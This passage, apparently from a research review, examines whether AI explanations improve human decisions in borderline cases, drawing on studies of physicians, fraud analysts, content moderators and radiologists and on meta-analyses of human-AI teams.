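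Physicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, and they were fairly good at resisting wrong advice. All the explanations made laypeople more accurate, largely because laypeople then deferred to the AI more often. The plain-language explanations persuaded laypeople most and raised their confidence even when the AI was wrong. Vague, generic reasons were often more convincing than specific ones.

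That last result is a problem for the argument. Reasons given in ordinary words are human-aligned in form, but people can't check them if they are vague. People seem to have favored the explanations because they sounded right. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that the people AI could help most are often the ones it is most likely to mislead.

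Several differences between the experiments could explain why these results don't match the gain among dermatologists. Primary care physicians see fewer suspicious moles and may be less able to judge whether a stated reason is sound. Their task was also open-ended, so if they rejected the AI's suggestion they still had many diagnoses to consider, while the dermatologists chose between two. The language model's reasons were also unrestricted, while the melanoma system could name only features that dermatologists had defined and trained it to detect. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered.

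Participants also relied on the AI more when they saw the explanation before forming their own view. The published findings suggest asking users to commit to an initial diagnosis before they see the AI's advice, so that they have something to compare it with. In a truly borderline case, though, that first diagnosis may be close to a guess.

### Where doctors and the AI are each unsure

The Xu study also found that the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but worse when an image contained unusual features or irrelevant objects. So cases that are hard for one are not always hard for the other. This matters for the argument's first premise, because an explanation can't help a doctor much if the case is as hard for the doctor as it is for the AI.

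*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* provides clearer evidence. It compared an AI model with physicians on the same chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The physicians were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low, and the AI was often more accurate than the physicians when they lacked confidence. The AI did better on the easier X-rays and the physicians on the difficult ones.

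These cases are borderline in the sense that their scores are near the threshold, and doctors could contribute to them without any explanation. In the study's best strategy, the AI read every X-ray first and passed low-confidence cases to a physician. This combination was more accurate than either the AI or the physicians alone. The model's uncertainty estimates were also better than the physicians' estimates of their own uncertainty, which makes this division of labour possible.

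Nguyen and colleagues found the same benefit from dividing the work between people and an AI when laypeople classified photographs. With doctors, the gain again came from deciding whether the AI or the doctor should judge each case. Nobody has yet reported whether an explanation would have helped the doctors with the X-rays that the AI left to them.

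## Studies of analysts, moderators and clinicians at work

At some online retailers, software approves or declines the clear orders, and fraud analysts review the uncertain ones. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues tested whether explanations help these analysts (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022).

Studies of people at work, or in similar conditions, are more realistic than most experiments because the participants do the task for a living and can often ask a colleague instead of deciding. But experts are scarce, so researchers can rarely compare large groups. When researchers observe ordinary work, they may never learn which decisions were right.

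### Fraud analysts and the uncertain orders

The retailer's model gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1000. Software approves orders that score below 500 (82.1 percent of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2 percent). Analysts review the orders in between. They can approve an order, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. The experiment used orders that scored from 500 to 617, so they were borderline by the model's score, although the analysts may have found some of them easy.

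Three professional analysts took part, which was everyone available for this job. They reviewed past orders under seven conditions, with 500 orders in each:

- One condition showed only the order's details, such as the addresses, the items and the card's history.
- One added the model's score.
- Three added the score and an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) or TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six features that had influenced the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.
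- Two added the score and a fake explanation, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

Showing the score without an explanation serves as the label-only condition, though a score also shows how uncertain the model is. The real explanations are model-internal because they report weights, but analysts could check many of the listed facts against the order. The experiment did not include a more human-aligned alternative, such as similar past orders.

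Accuracy is a poor measure of this work because missing a fraud costs the retailer more than declining a good customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

lost revenue = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders declined + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

Declining a legitimate $100 order costs the retailer $80 on average, because it has a 50 percent chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10 percent chance of losing $300 in later purchases. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, which includes penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Given these costs, and ignoring the option to escalate, an analyst should decline an order once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21 percent.

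About 15 percent of the orders were fraudulent, so approving every order would have been 85 percent accurate, better than the analysts did in any condition. But if all orders had the same value, it would also have lost about 13 percent of possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

| Shown with the order's details | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Lost revenue | Seconds per order | Escalated |
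|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

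The score made the analysts faster and more accurate (p = 0.03 for accuracy). They declined fewer legitimate orders but missed about as much fraud as before, so lost revenue hardly changed. Adding a real explanation to the score did not significantly change accuracy, lost revenue or the escalation rate, but it slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds per order with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03).

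Analysts also caught less fraud when they saw an explanation, whether real or fake. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders, so a drop of ten points could be due to chance. Still, nothing in the results suggests that explanations helped analysts find fraud the score had not already revealed.

### Escalation, confidence and reading time

Analysts escalate an order when they don't know what to decide. Seeing the score cut the escalation rate by more than half, much as AI advice led people to answer film questions they would otherwise have declined, but the analysts' decisions got no worse.

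The times in the table include ten minutes for each escalated order. By a rough calculation, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. Without the added ten minutes, analysts averaged about 38 seconds with the score alone, 42 to 49 with a real explanation and 49 to 53 with a fake one. These adjusted times don't support Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the fake ones, which came last.

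Explanations raised confidence without improving decisions. Analysts said they were sure of 12 percent of their decisions with the details alone, 24 percent with the score, and 27 to 36 percent with a real explanation. They were most often sure with LIME, which also had the highest lost revenue, although the difference in revenue was not significant. They rated the information much lower when the explanation was fake, so they noticed something was wrong with it, but their decisions were about as good as with real explanations.

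In interviews, one analyst said they abandoned explanations that made no sense, while another double-checked them. The analysts wanted reasons they could easily verify elsewhere in the order or compare with their team's usual practice, and they wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier orders. The request for reasons they could verify in the order is close to Fok and Weld's idea of verifiability, and the request for past accuracy resembles the information about errors that Chen and colleagues proposed.

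Amarasinghe and colleagues raise the possibility that feature weights are unsuited to borderline cases because the model is less confident there. That would be a problem for model-internal explanations, but it wouldn't show that human-aligned ones do better.

Using a real workplace limited the study's design. With only three analysts, the researchers could not assign different people to different conditions, so everyone saw the details alone first, then the score, then the explanations. Any benefit from practice would have favoured the explanations, which strengthens the finding that they did not help. However, the analysts got no feedback on their decisions, and with feedback they might have learned to use the explanations better. The researchers also counted results as significant below p = 0.10, which is looser than the usual 0.05.

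### An earlier study that favoured explanations

The same three analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment with the same retailer, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021). It also used orders from the uncertain band and tested the same three methods, with feature names translated into plain language. Accuracy was 62.0 percent with the details alone, 51.0 percent with the score, and 56.5 to 59.7 percent with the score and an explanation. Explanations seemed to restore much of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score.

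Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations in that experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The earlier design was also less realistic, because half of the orders were fraudulent, analysts could not escalate, and a missed fraud counted the same as a declined customer. The analysts, who were used to seeing little fraud, approved most of the orders and caught only 25 to 36 percent of the fraud.

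The change in the share of fraud does not fully explain why the results differ, because they still differ in balanced accuracy, which largely removes the direct effect of that share on measured accuracy. In the later study, balanced accuracy calculated from the published rates was about 65 percent with the details alone, 69 percent with the score, and 64 to 65 percent with a real explanation. The score therefore helped and adding explanations hurt, the reverse of the first experiment. The unusual amount of fraud may have confused the analysts in the first experiment, but with only 200 to 300 orders per condition, some of the difference is probably noise.

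### Moderators and highlighted phrases

Social media companies also leave uncertain cases to people. Software removes posts that it classifies as violations with high confidence, and trained moderators judge the rest, including posts that users report. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judge 2,400 posts, a third without an explanation, a third with a generic one and a third with a structured one.

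A generic explanation stated the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. A structured explanation highlighted phrases in the post and labelled the role of each. In a post that called immigrants parasites, for example, it would mark "immigrants" as the target and the rest as a dehumanising comparison. Both kinds are human-aligned, but only the structured kind shows moderators which parts of the post to check.

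Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds per post (p < 0.001), or about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts. Generic explanations made no difference (p = 0.94). Neither kind significantly changed accuracy, even for posts shown with a wrong explanation, so the moderators do not seem to have worked faster by following the explanations blindly.

Nine moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations, thirteen did not change and three became slower. All three who slowed down had seen the structured explanations first, when they were still getting used to posts unlike the ones they usually judged.

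People wrote and tagged the explanations because the best model available at the time was too unreliable. The researchers then made some of them wrong, leaving 80 percent correct. The results therefore show how moderators use good explanations, not how well a model of that period could have supported them. The study had no condition with only a label, although a generic explanation comes close because it gives little more than the rule the post breaks.

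Calabrese and colleagues did not select borderline posts, and they assumed that the policy gives one correct answer for every post. But their survey of the moderators suggests that doubt affects whether people read explanations. Of the 25 moderators, 20 looked at generic explanations only when in doubt and 3 ignored them. Fifteen used structured explanations consistently, and 8 used them only when in doubt. An average over all posts could therefore hide a benefit in the few cases where moderators were unsure.

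Structured explanations may still not provide the information an unsure moderator needs. The moderators said their doubts usually came from slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context. Highlighting a slang word does not explain its meaning. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding written explanations for complex posts, which might improve accuracy but not speed.

*Hate Explained* reports that tags can improve accuracy too. One hundred participants moderated posts in seven settings, which included tags for the post's intent, tags for the group it concerned, the model's probabilities and randomised versions of the tags. Participants were significantly more accurate with intent tags, and they outperformed the machine classifiers by 12.9 percent. This looks like complementary performance, but the experiment did not examine borderline posts separately.

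### Written reasons for ambiguous posts

*The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements among Reddit moderators, found disputes in about one in seven cases. Many concerned sensitive or ambiguous content such as trolling and harassment. Human moderators often reverse automated removals, especially as they gain experience. The language models tested in the study did worse on disputed cases than on undisputed ones, so the explanations they write may be least reliable where moderators most want help.

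*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends that a model handle easy posts quickly and give human experts good reasons in hard cases, where a post involves conflicting values, cultural context or unclear intent. This applies the argument for human-aligned explanations to moderation, but it is a proposal and not a measured result.

The closest experiment tested people who report posts, not the moderators who judge them. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the provision of German criminal law each one violated. One group worked alone. A second group used an AI that highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. A third group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected.

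Each participant saw two illegal posts among ten harmless ones. Those with AI support received correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on the other. Some of the AI's errors were close to the right answer, such as suggesting the law on incitement to crime for a post that broke the law on hate speech. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for several provisions chose the right one more often than people who saw a single recommendation. Their mistakes were also legally closer to the right answer, particularly when the AI's error was plausible or its suggestion too broad.

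People worked faster with the single recommendation when it was right, but the reasons they wrote in their reports were no better than when they worked alone, and sometimes worse. Both kinds of support used ordinary language, so familiar wording was not enough to protect people from a plausible error. The result supports Fok and Weld's suggestion to present evidence for several answers. However, only one of the formats recommended an answer, and there was no label-only condition, so removing the recommendation may have helped as much as adding the arguments.

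Reasons may work better when they point to evidence that settles the question. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking requests for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond. Reviewers check requirements such as whether the documents show an agreement to the debt, and the assistant cites its evidence. Across 204 paired comparisons, people with the assistant were significantly more accurate than people without it and 24 to 34 percent faster, depending on the requirement.

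A reviewer can open a cited document and check whether it contains the agreement, much as a person can trace a path through a maze. This ability to check could explain the improvement, but so could the assistant's answers, because the study compared assisted reviewers with unaided ones. The result also doesn't apply directly to borderline cases, since many of the requirements may have been easy to verify.

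### Radiologists whose AI gave no reasons

In ordinary hospital work, radiologists often have to deal with AI results that conflict with their own judgment and come without an explanation. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing such work in three departments of a large US hospital. They studied 40 radiologists and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses.

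The radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI's result. For lung scans and mammograms, the AI marked suspicious areas on the images. For X-rays of children's hands, it estimated bone age, which doctors use to investigate delayed growth. The AI disagreed with the radiologists in most of the cases the researchers observed, and this made radiologists in all three departments less certain. Yet only the lung-scan radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final diagnoses.

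The lung radiologists investigated each disagreement. A CT scan is a stack of images, so they could scroll through it to see whether a white spot continued like a blood vessel or ended abruptly like a nodule. They also adjusted the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist examined three spots that only the AI had marked, accepted two as nodules and rejected the third.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. Each evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, with less than three minutes per case, and years of unexplained disagreements had convinced them that the AI added little. The children's radiologists compared each X-ray with a textbook that showed a standard hand for each year of age, but the AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months". They couldn't confirm such a precise figure with the textbook, so they looked at the X-ray again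 and rarely changed their minds.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to investigate an AI's result when it can reduce their uncertainty, they have time, and they have other rich evidence to examine. The lung radiologists could check an unexplained mark because the scan contained the evidence. This supports Guo and colleagues' view that the explanation itself need not be verifiable.

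The kind of doubt radiologists faced may also have mattered. Lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and a mark helps with that. Breast radiologists struggled more to decide whether an abnormality they had already found was malignant, which a mark cannot settle. Named features might have helped them more, but nobody at the hospital tested this.

The bone-age software could have produced saliency maps, but the hospital had not installed that function. A map might have answered the radiologists' question about whether the AI had used the fingers or the wrist, but it would not have explained the extra eight months. Lebovitz and colleagues also warn that explanations take time to read, so even good ones might go unused in a department as busy as breast imaging.

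The researchers observed habits that a short experiment would miss, such as doctors dismissing an AI's advice because of years of frustration. But they had no reliable record of which diagnoses were correct, so they could not tell whether the lung radiologists' changes made the diagnoses more accurate. The departments also differed in their software, images and workload, so it is hard to tell why the doctors in each one acted as they did. Many of the cases were borderline in the sense that the radiologist was unsure or disagreed with the AI, but the researchers did not sort them by the AI's score.

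### How rarely anyone measures the effect

Explanations could also affect difficult decisions in child welfare, where call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. Software could show them risk factors in plain words. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2022 study of AI support for child welfare workers as part of a growing body of research with the people who would use explanations. They note that much of this research explores what users need without measuring whether explanations improve their decisions.

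Evidence on the effects of explanations is also scarce for medical imaging outside specialist departments. In *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of AI for devices such as handheld ultrasound scanners and portable X-ray machines. Explanations could matter a great deal in these settings because the user is often not a specialist and may have no expert nearby to ask about an uncertain case.

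The review included 20 studies from 15 countries, with about 78,000 patients. Fifteen did not mention explainability, and only two showed explanations to users. None tested whether clinicians understood an explanation or whether it changed their decisions. The review left out radiology departments and analyses of archived images, so it does not cover most reader studies. The included studies are closer to everyday care than reader studies are, but none measured patient outcomes.

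## Reviews that pool many studies

An experiment with a few dozen participants is usually too small to detect a gain of one or two percentage points. Researchers can combine many experiments in a meta-analysis to estimate the average effect more precisely and look for conditions that make it larger or smaller.

Because experiments use different tasks and scales, analysts first convert each result to a common unit, usually Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) applied it to Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task. People who saw if-then rules averaged 60.0 percent, compared with 63.9 percent for those who saw only the label.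 The standard deviation was about 7 points, so *g* was −0.55. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

An explanation's average effect can differ from its effect in borderline cases. Suppose people judge 100 moles, 10 of them borderline, and their accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. An explanation that raises accuracy by 10 points on the borderline moles and changes nothing else raises overall accuracy by 1 point, so *g* is 0.1. An explanation that lowers accuracy by 8 points on the borderline moles and raises it by 2 points on the others has the same overall effect. Both would have the same effect size in a meta-analysis of overall accuracy, even though the second makes borderline decisions worse.

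### Adding an explanation to the label

Schemmer and colleagues found nine articles they could pool. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tripled that number. Both analyses covered classification tasks and compared people who saw the AI's label with an explanation to two other groups, one with only the label and one without AI. The table gives the average *g* with its 95 percent confidence interval:

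| Analysis | Articles | Compared with the label alone | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30), 11 comparisons | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79), 33 comparisons |
| Haag | 27 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), 68 comparisons | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76), 38 comparisons |

Explanations seem useful compared with having no AI, but they add very little to the AI's predicted label. With a standard deviation of 10 points, Haag's effect size of 0.09 is about one percentage point. The two analyses share some experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

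Even that one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor random assignment or selective reporting. The average effect of adding an explanation was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

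Schemmer and colleagues also counted confidence ratings as explanations. Two of their 11 comparisons with the label alone tested only confidence ratings, and those two comparisons made up about a fifth of the total weight.

Both analyses excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice can distort the comparison. The two melanoma studies and the test with neurosurgeons used this design, so the averages provide little evidence about doctors reading images.

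Haag also compared feature weights, counterfactuals and examples, and found that the type of explanation made no significant difference. This comes closest to a pooled test of human-aligned against model-internal explanations, but the three types don't correspond to those two families. In the butterfly experiment by Liu and colleagues, for instance, Haag would have classed both networks' explanations as example-based, although one network's examples helped people far more than the other's. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation's format and the task may matter more than the format alone, but the pooled studies seldom measured that fit.

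### Explanations in human-AI teams

The largest analyses address the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not reach complementary performance.

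Explanations hardly changed either result:

| | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without an explanation | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

The two rows come largely from different experiments, with different tasks and participants, so this is weaker evidence than a single experiment with a label-only condition would provide. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work.

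They found a much bigger difference when they compared experiments by whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. People and AI together did better than either alone where people were more accurate (0.46, 0.28 to 0.65), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate (−0.54, −0.71 to −0.37). If the same holds within a task, people should help most in cases they judge well and the AI doesn't, such as the low-confidence chest X-rays on which physicians outperformed a model. But the analysis compared whole experiments, and a person who is more accurate than the AI on average may still judge borderline cases poorly.

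The same team has since automated its method in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find, read and code experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same, although almost none of the experiments were in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

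This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). One possible cause is that generative models write better explanations than the older systems did. In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, GPT-5's explanations helped clearly more than its answers alone. Another possible cause is that the AI was usually better than people at decision tasks, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have raised their scores, as random shading did for readers of hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. They did not correct for the number of conditions they tested, and they do not report that explanations helped teams match whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

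### When saliency maps help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, a model-internal explanation. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without an explanation, 55 percent reported a benefit, 70 percent no effect and 30 percent a negative effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study could report several outcomes. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

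Much of the variation came from what people had to do. Some tasks were about the AI, such as predicting its answer or detecting a bias, and others were about the image itself:

| Task or image | Effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Detecting that an AI relies on something irrelevant | Usually helped |
| Working out why an AI confuses two similar classes | Did not help |
| Learning to tell similar classes apart, with a later test | Helped |
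| Classifying everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classifying similar species, or medical images | Rarely helped, sometimes harmed |
| Diagnosing a disease that is present | Helped in one study |
| Examining an image without disease | Harmed in the same study |

A doctor judging a borderline mole faces the kind of task where maps did badly. The effect of maps also depended on whether the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, but in tasks about the image they helped only when it was right, so they would not help someone catch its errors.

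Müller found several studies in which maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. When a map highlights a sensible area, people tend to infer that the answer is right. One study found that well-placed maps increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. There is less evidence about uncertain answers. Müller reports that maps led people to agree more with the AI when it was unconfident and less when it was confident, but this finding comes from a single experiment by Cau and colleagues.

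Three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022) come closest to testing hard images in the review. People in these experiments learned to predict an AI's answers. The maps became less useful as the features that separated the two classes became more alike. They helped with two kinds of leaf but not with two fox species that the AI often confused. Müller suggests that the maps probably failed because they looked almost the same for right and wrong answers, much like Rudin's two maps of the husky. Borderline images are likely to have this problem, though people in these experiments were not classifying the images themselves.

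The review offers some support for human-aligned explanations. Standard saliency maps did worse in 76 percent of the 25 studies that compared them with an extended version or another kind of explanation. All six studies that combined maps with concept-based explanations found the combination more helpful than the map alone, presumably because it shows people what the AI detected as well as where.

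But five of those six studies asked people about the AI, for instance whether it relied on a bias, and the sixth asked them to sort images into groups. None tested whether people made better decisions about a doubtful case. About half of the publications in the review used the user study to evaluate their own technical innovation, which may have favoured the newer methods.

### What clinicians report and what they decide

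Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Only eight had a low risk of bias. Most of the others had a high risk, often because so few clinicians took part. The reviewers rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk.

Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of 34. The second count includes improvements over working without AI, which may not be due to the explanations. For example, the reviewers count the test with neurosurgeons as positive, although nearly all of the gain came with the AI's label alone.

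The eight studies with a low risk of bias show a clearer split. Ud Din and colleagues describe the effect on diagnoses for three of them, and the explanation didn't help in any of the three. Two are the tests with neurosurgeons and with clinicians diagnosing breast cancer. The neurosurgeons changed some decisions because of the saliency map, and 31 percent of those changes were for the worse. In the third study, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions with heatmaps while reading chest X-rays of real patients with suspected COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses.

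For the other five, the reviewers mainly describe ratings or comprehension tests, mostly with favourable results. In one survey, 97 clinicians found heatmaps easy to understand and trustworthy. But when 27 ophthalmologists rated their own understanding of an AI's output, they often overestimated it, so clinicians may rate an explanation highly without even having understood it.

The three studies of diagnoses all used explanations that marked areas of an image, so their results are not evidence against explanations that use examples or named features. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that those formats look more promising. They cite a study of 118 people in which counterfactual images, altered to change the AI's answer, got better ratings than two kinds of saliency map. However, the participants were not experts, and the advantage was in understanding, trust and satisfaction. In the largest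 study of concept-based explanations, 46 clinicians judged how useful the explanations were for ultrasound scans in pregnancy.

Evidence about decisions comes from smaller groups. Sixteen clinicians became more accurate when they saw similar past cases, and ten did so when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, as Fok and Weld had suggested. Of six studies, only these two also found that explanations made clinicians less inclined to accept the AI's errors. Named features do not guarantee this benefit, since they also made the six radiologists who diagnosed lung nodules more confident in the AI's wrong predictions. The reviewers discuss that result under saliency maps and similar methods, but it is evidence against the formats they favour.

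The review also mentions a larger experiment, which it excluded because people had designed the explanations by hand. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced overreliance.

### Why the pooled results cannot separate hard cases

None of these reviews compares the effect of explanations in borderline and clear cases. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues coded eleven features of each experiment, including the type of data, the participants' expertise and whether the AI displayed its confidence, but not the difficulty of the cases.

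The way they calculated effect sizes would have made that comparison difficult anyway. If participant *i* judges *M* cases and *x*ᵢⱼ is the score on case *j*, the analysis uses only the participant's average:

*x*ᵢ = (1/*M*) Σ *x*ᵢⱼ

After this step, a correct answer on an obvious mole counts the same as one on a mole that experts disagree about. An analyst could still compare experiments that used only hard cases with experiments that used only easy ones, but most published experiments mix the two or don't report how hard their cases were.

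Attempts to make studies comparable can also remove unusual cases. One article in the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues had tested people both on cases like those in the AI's training data and on cases unlike them, but the meta-analysis included only the familiar cases. Unfamiliar cases need not lie near the decision boundary, though people have particular reason to doubt the label in them.
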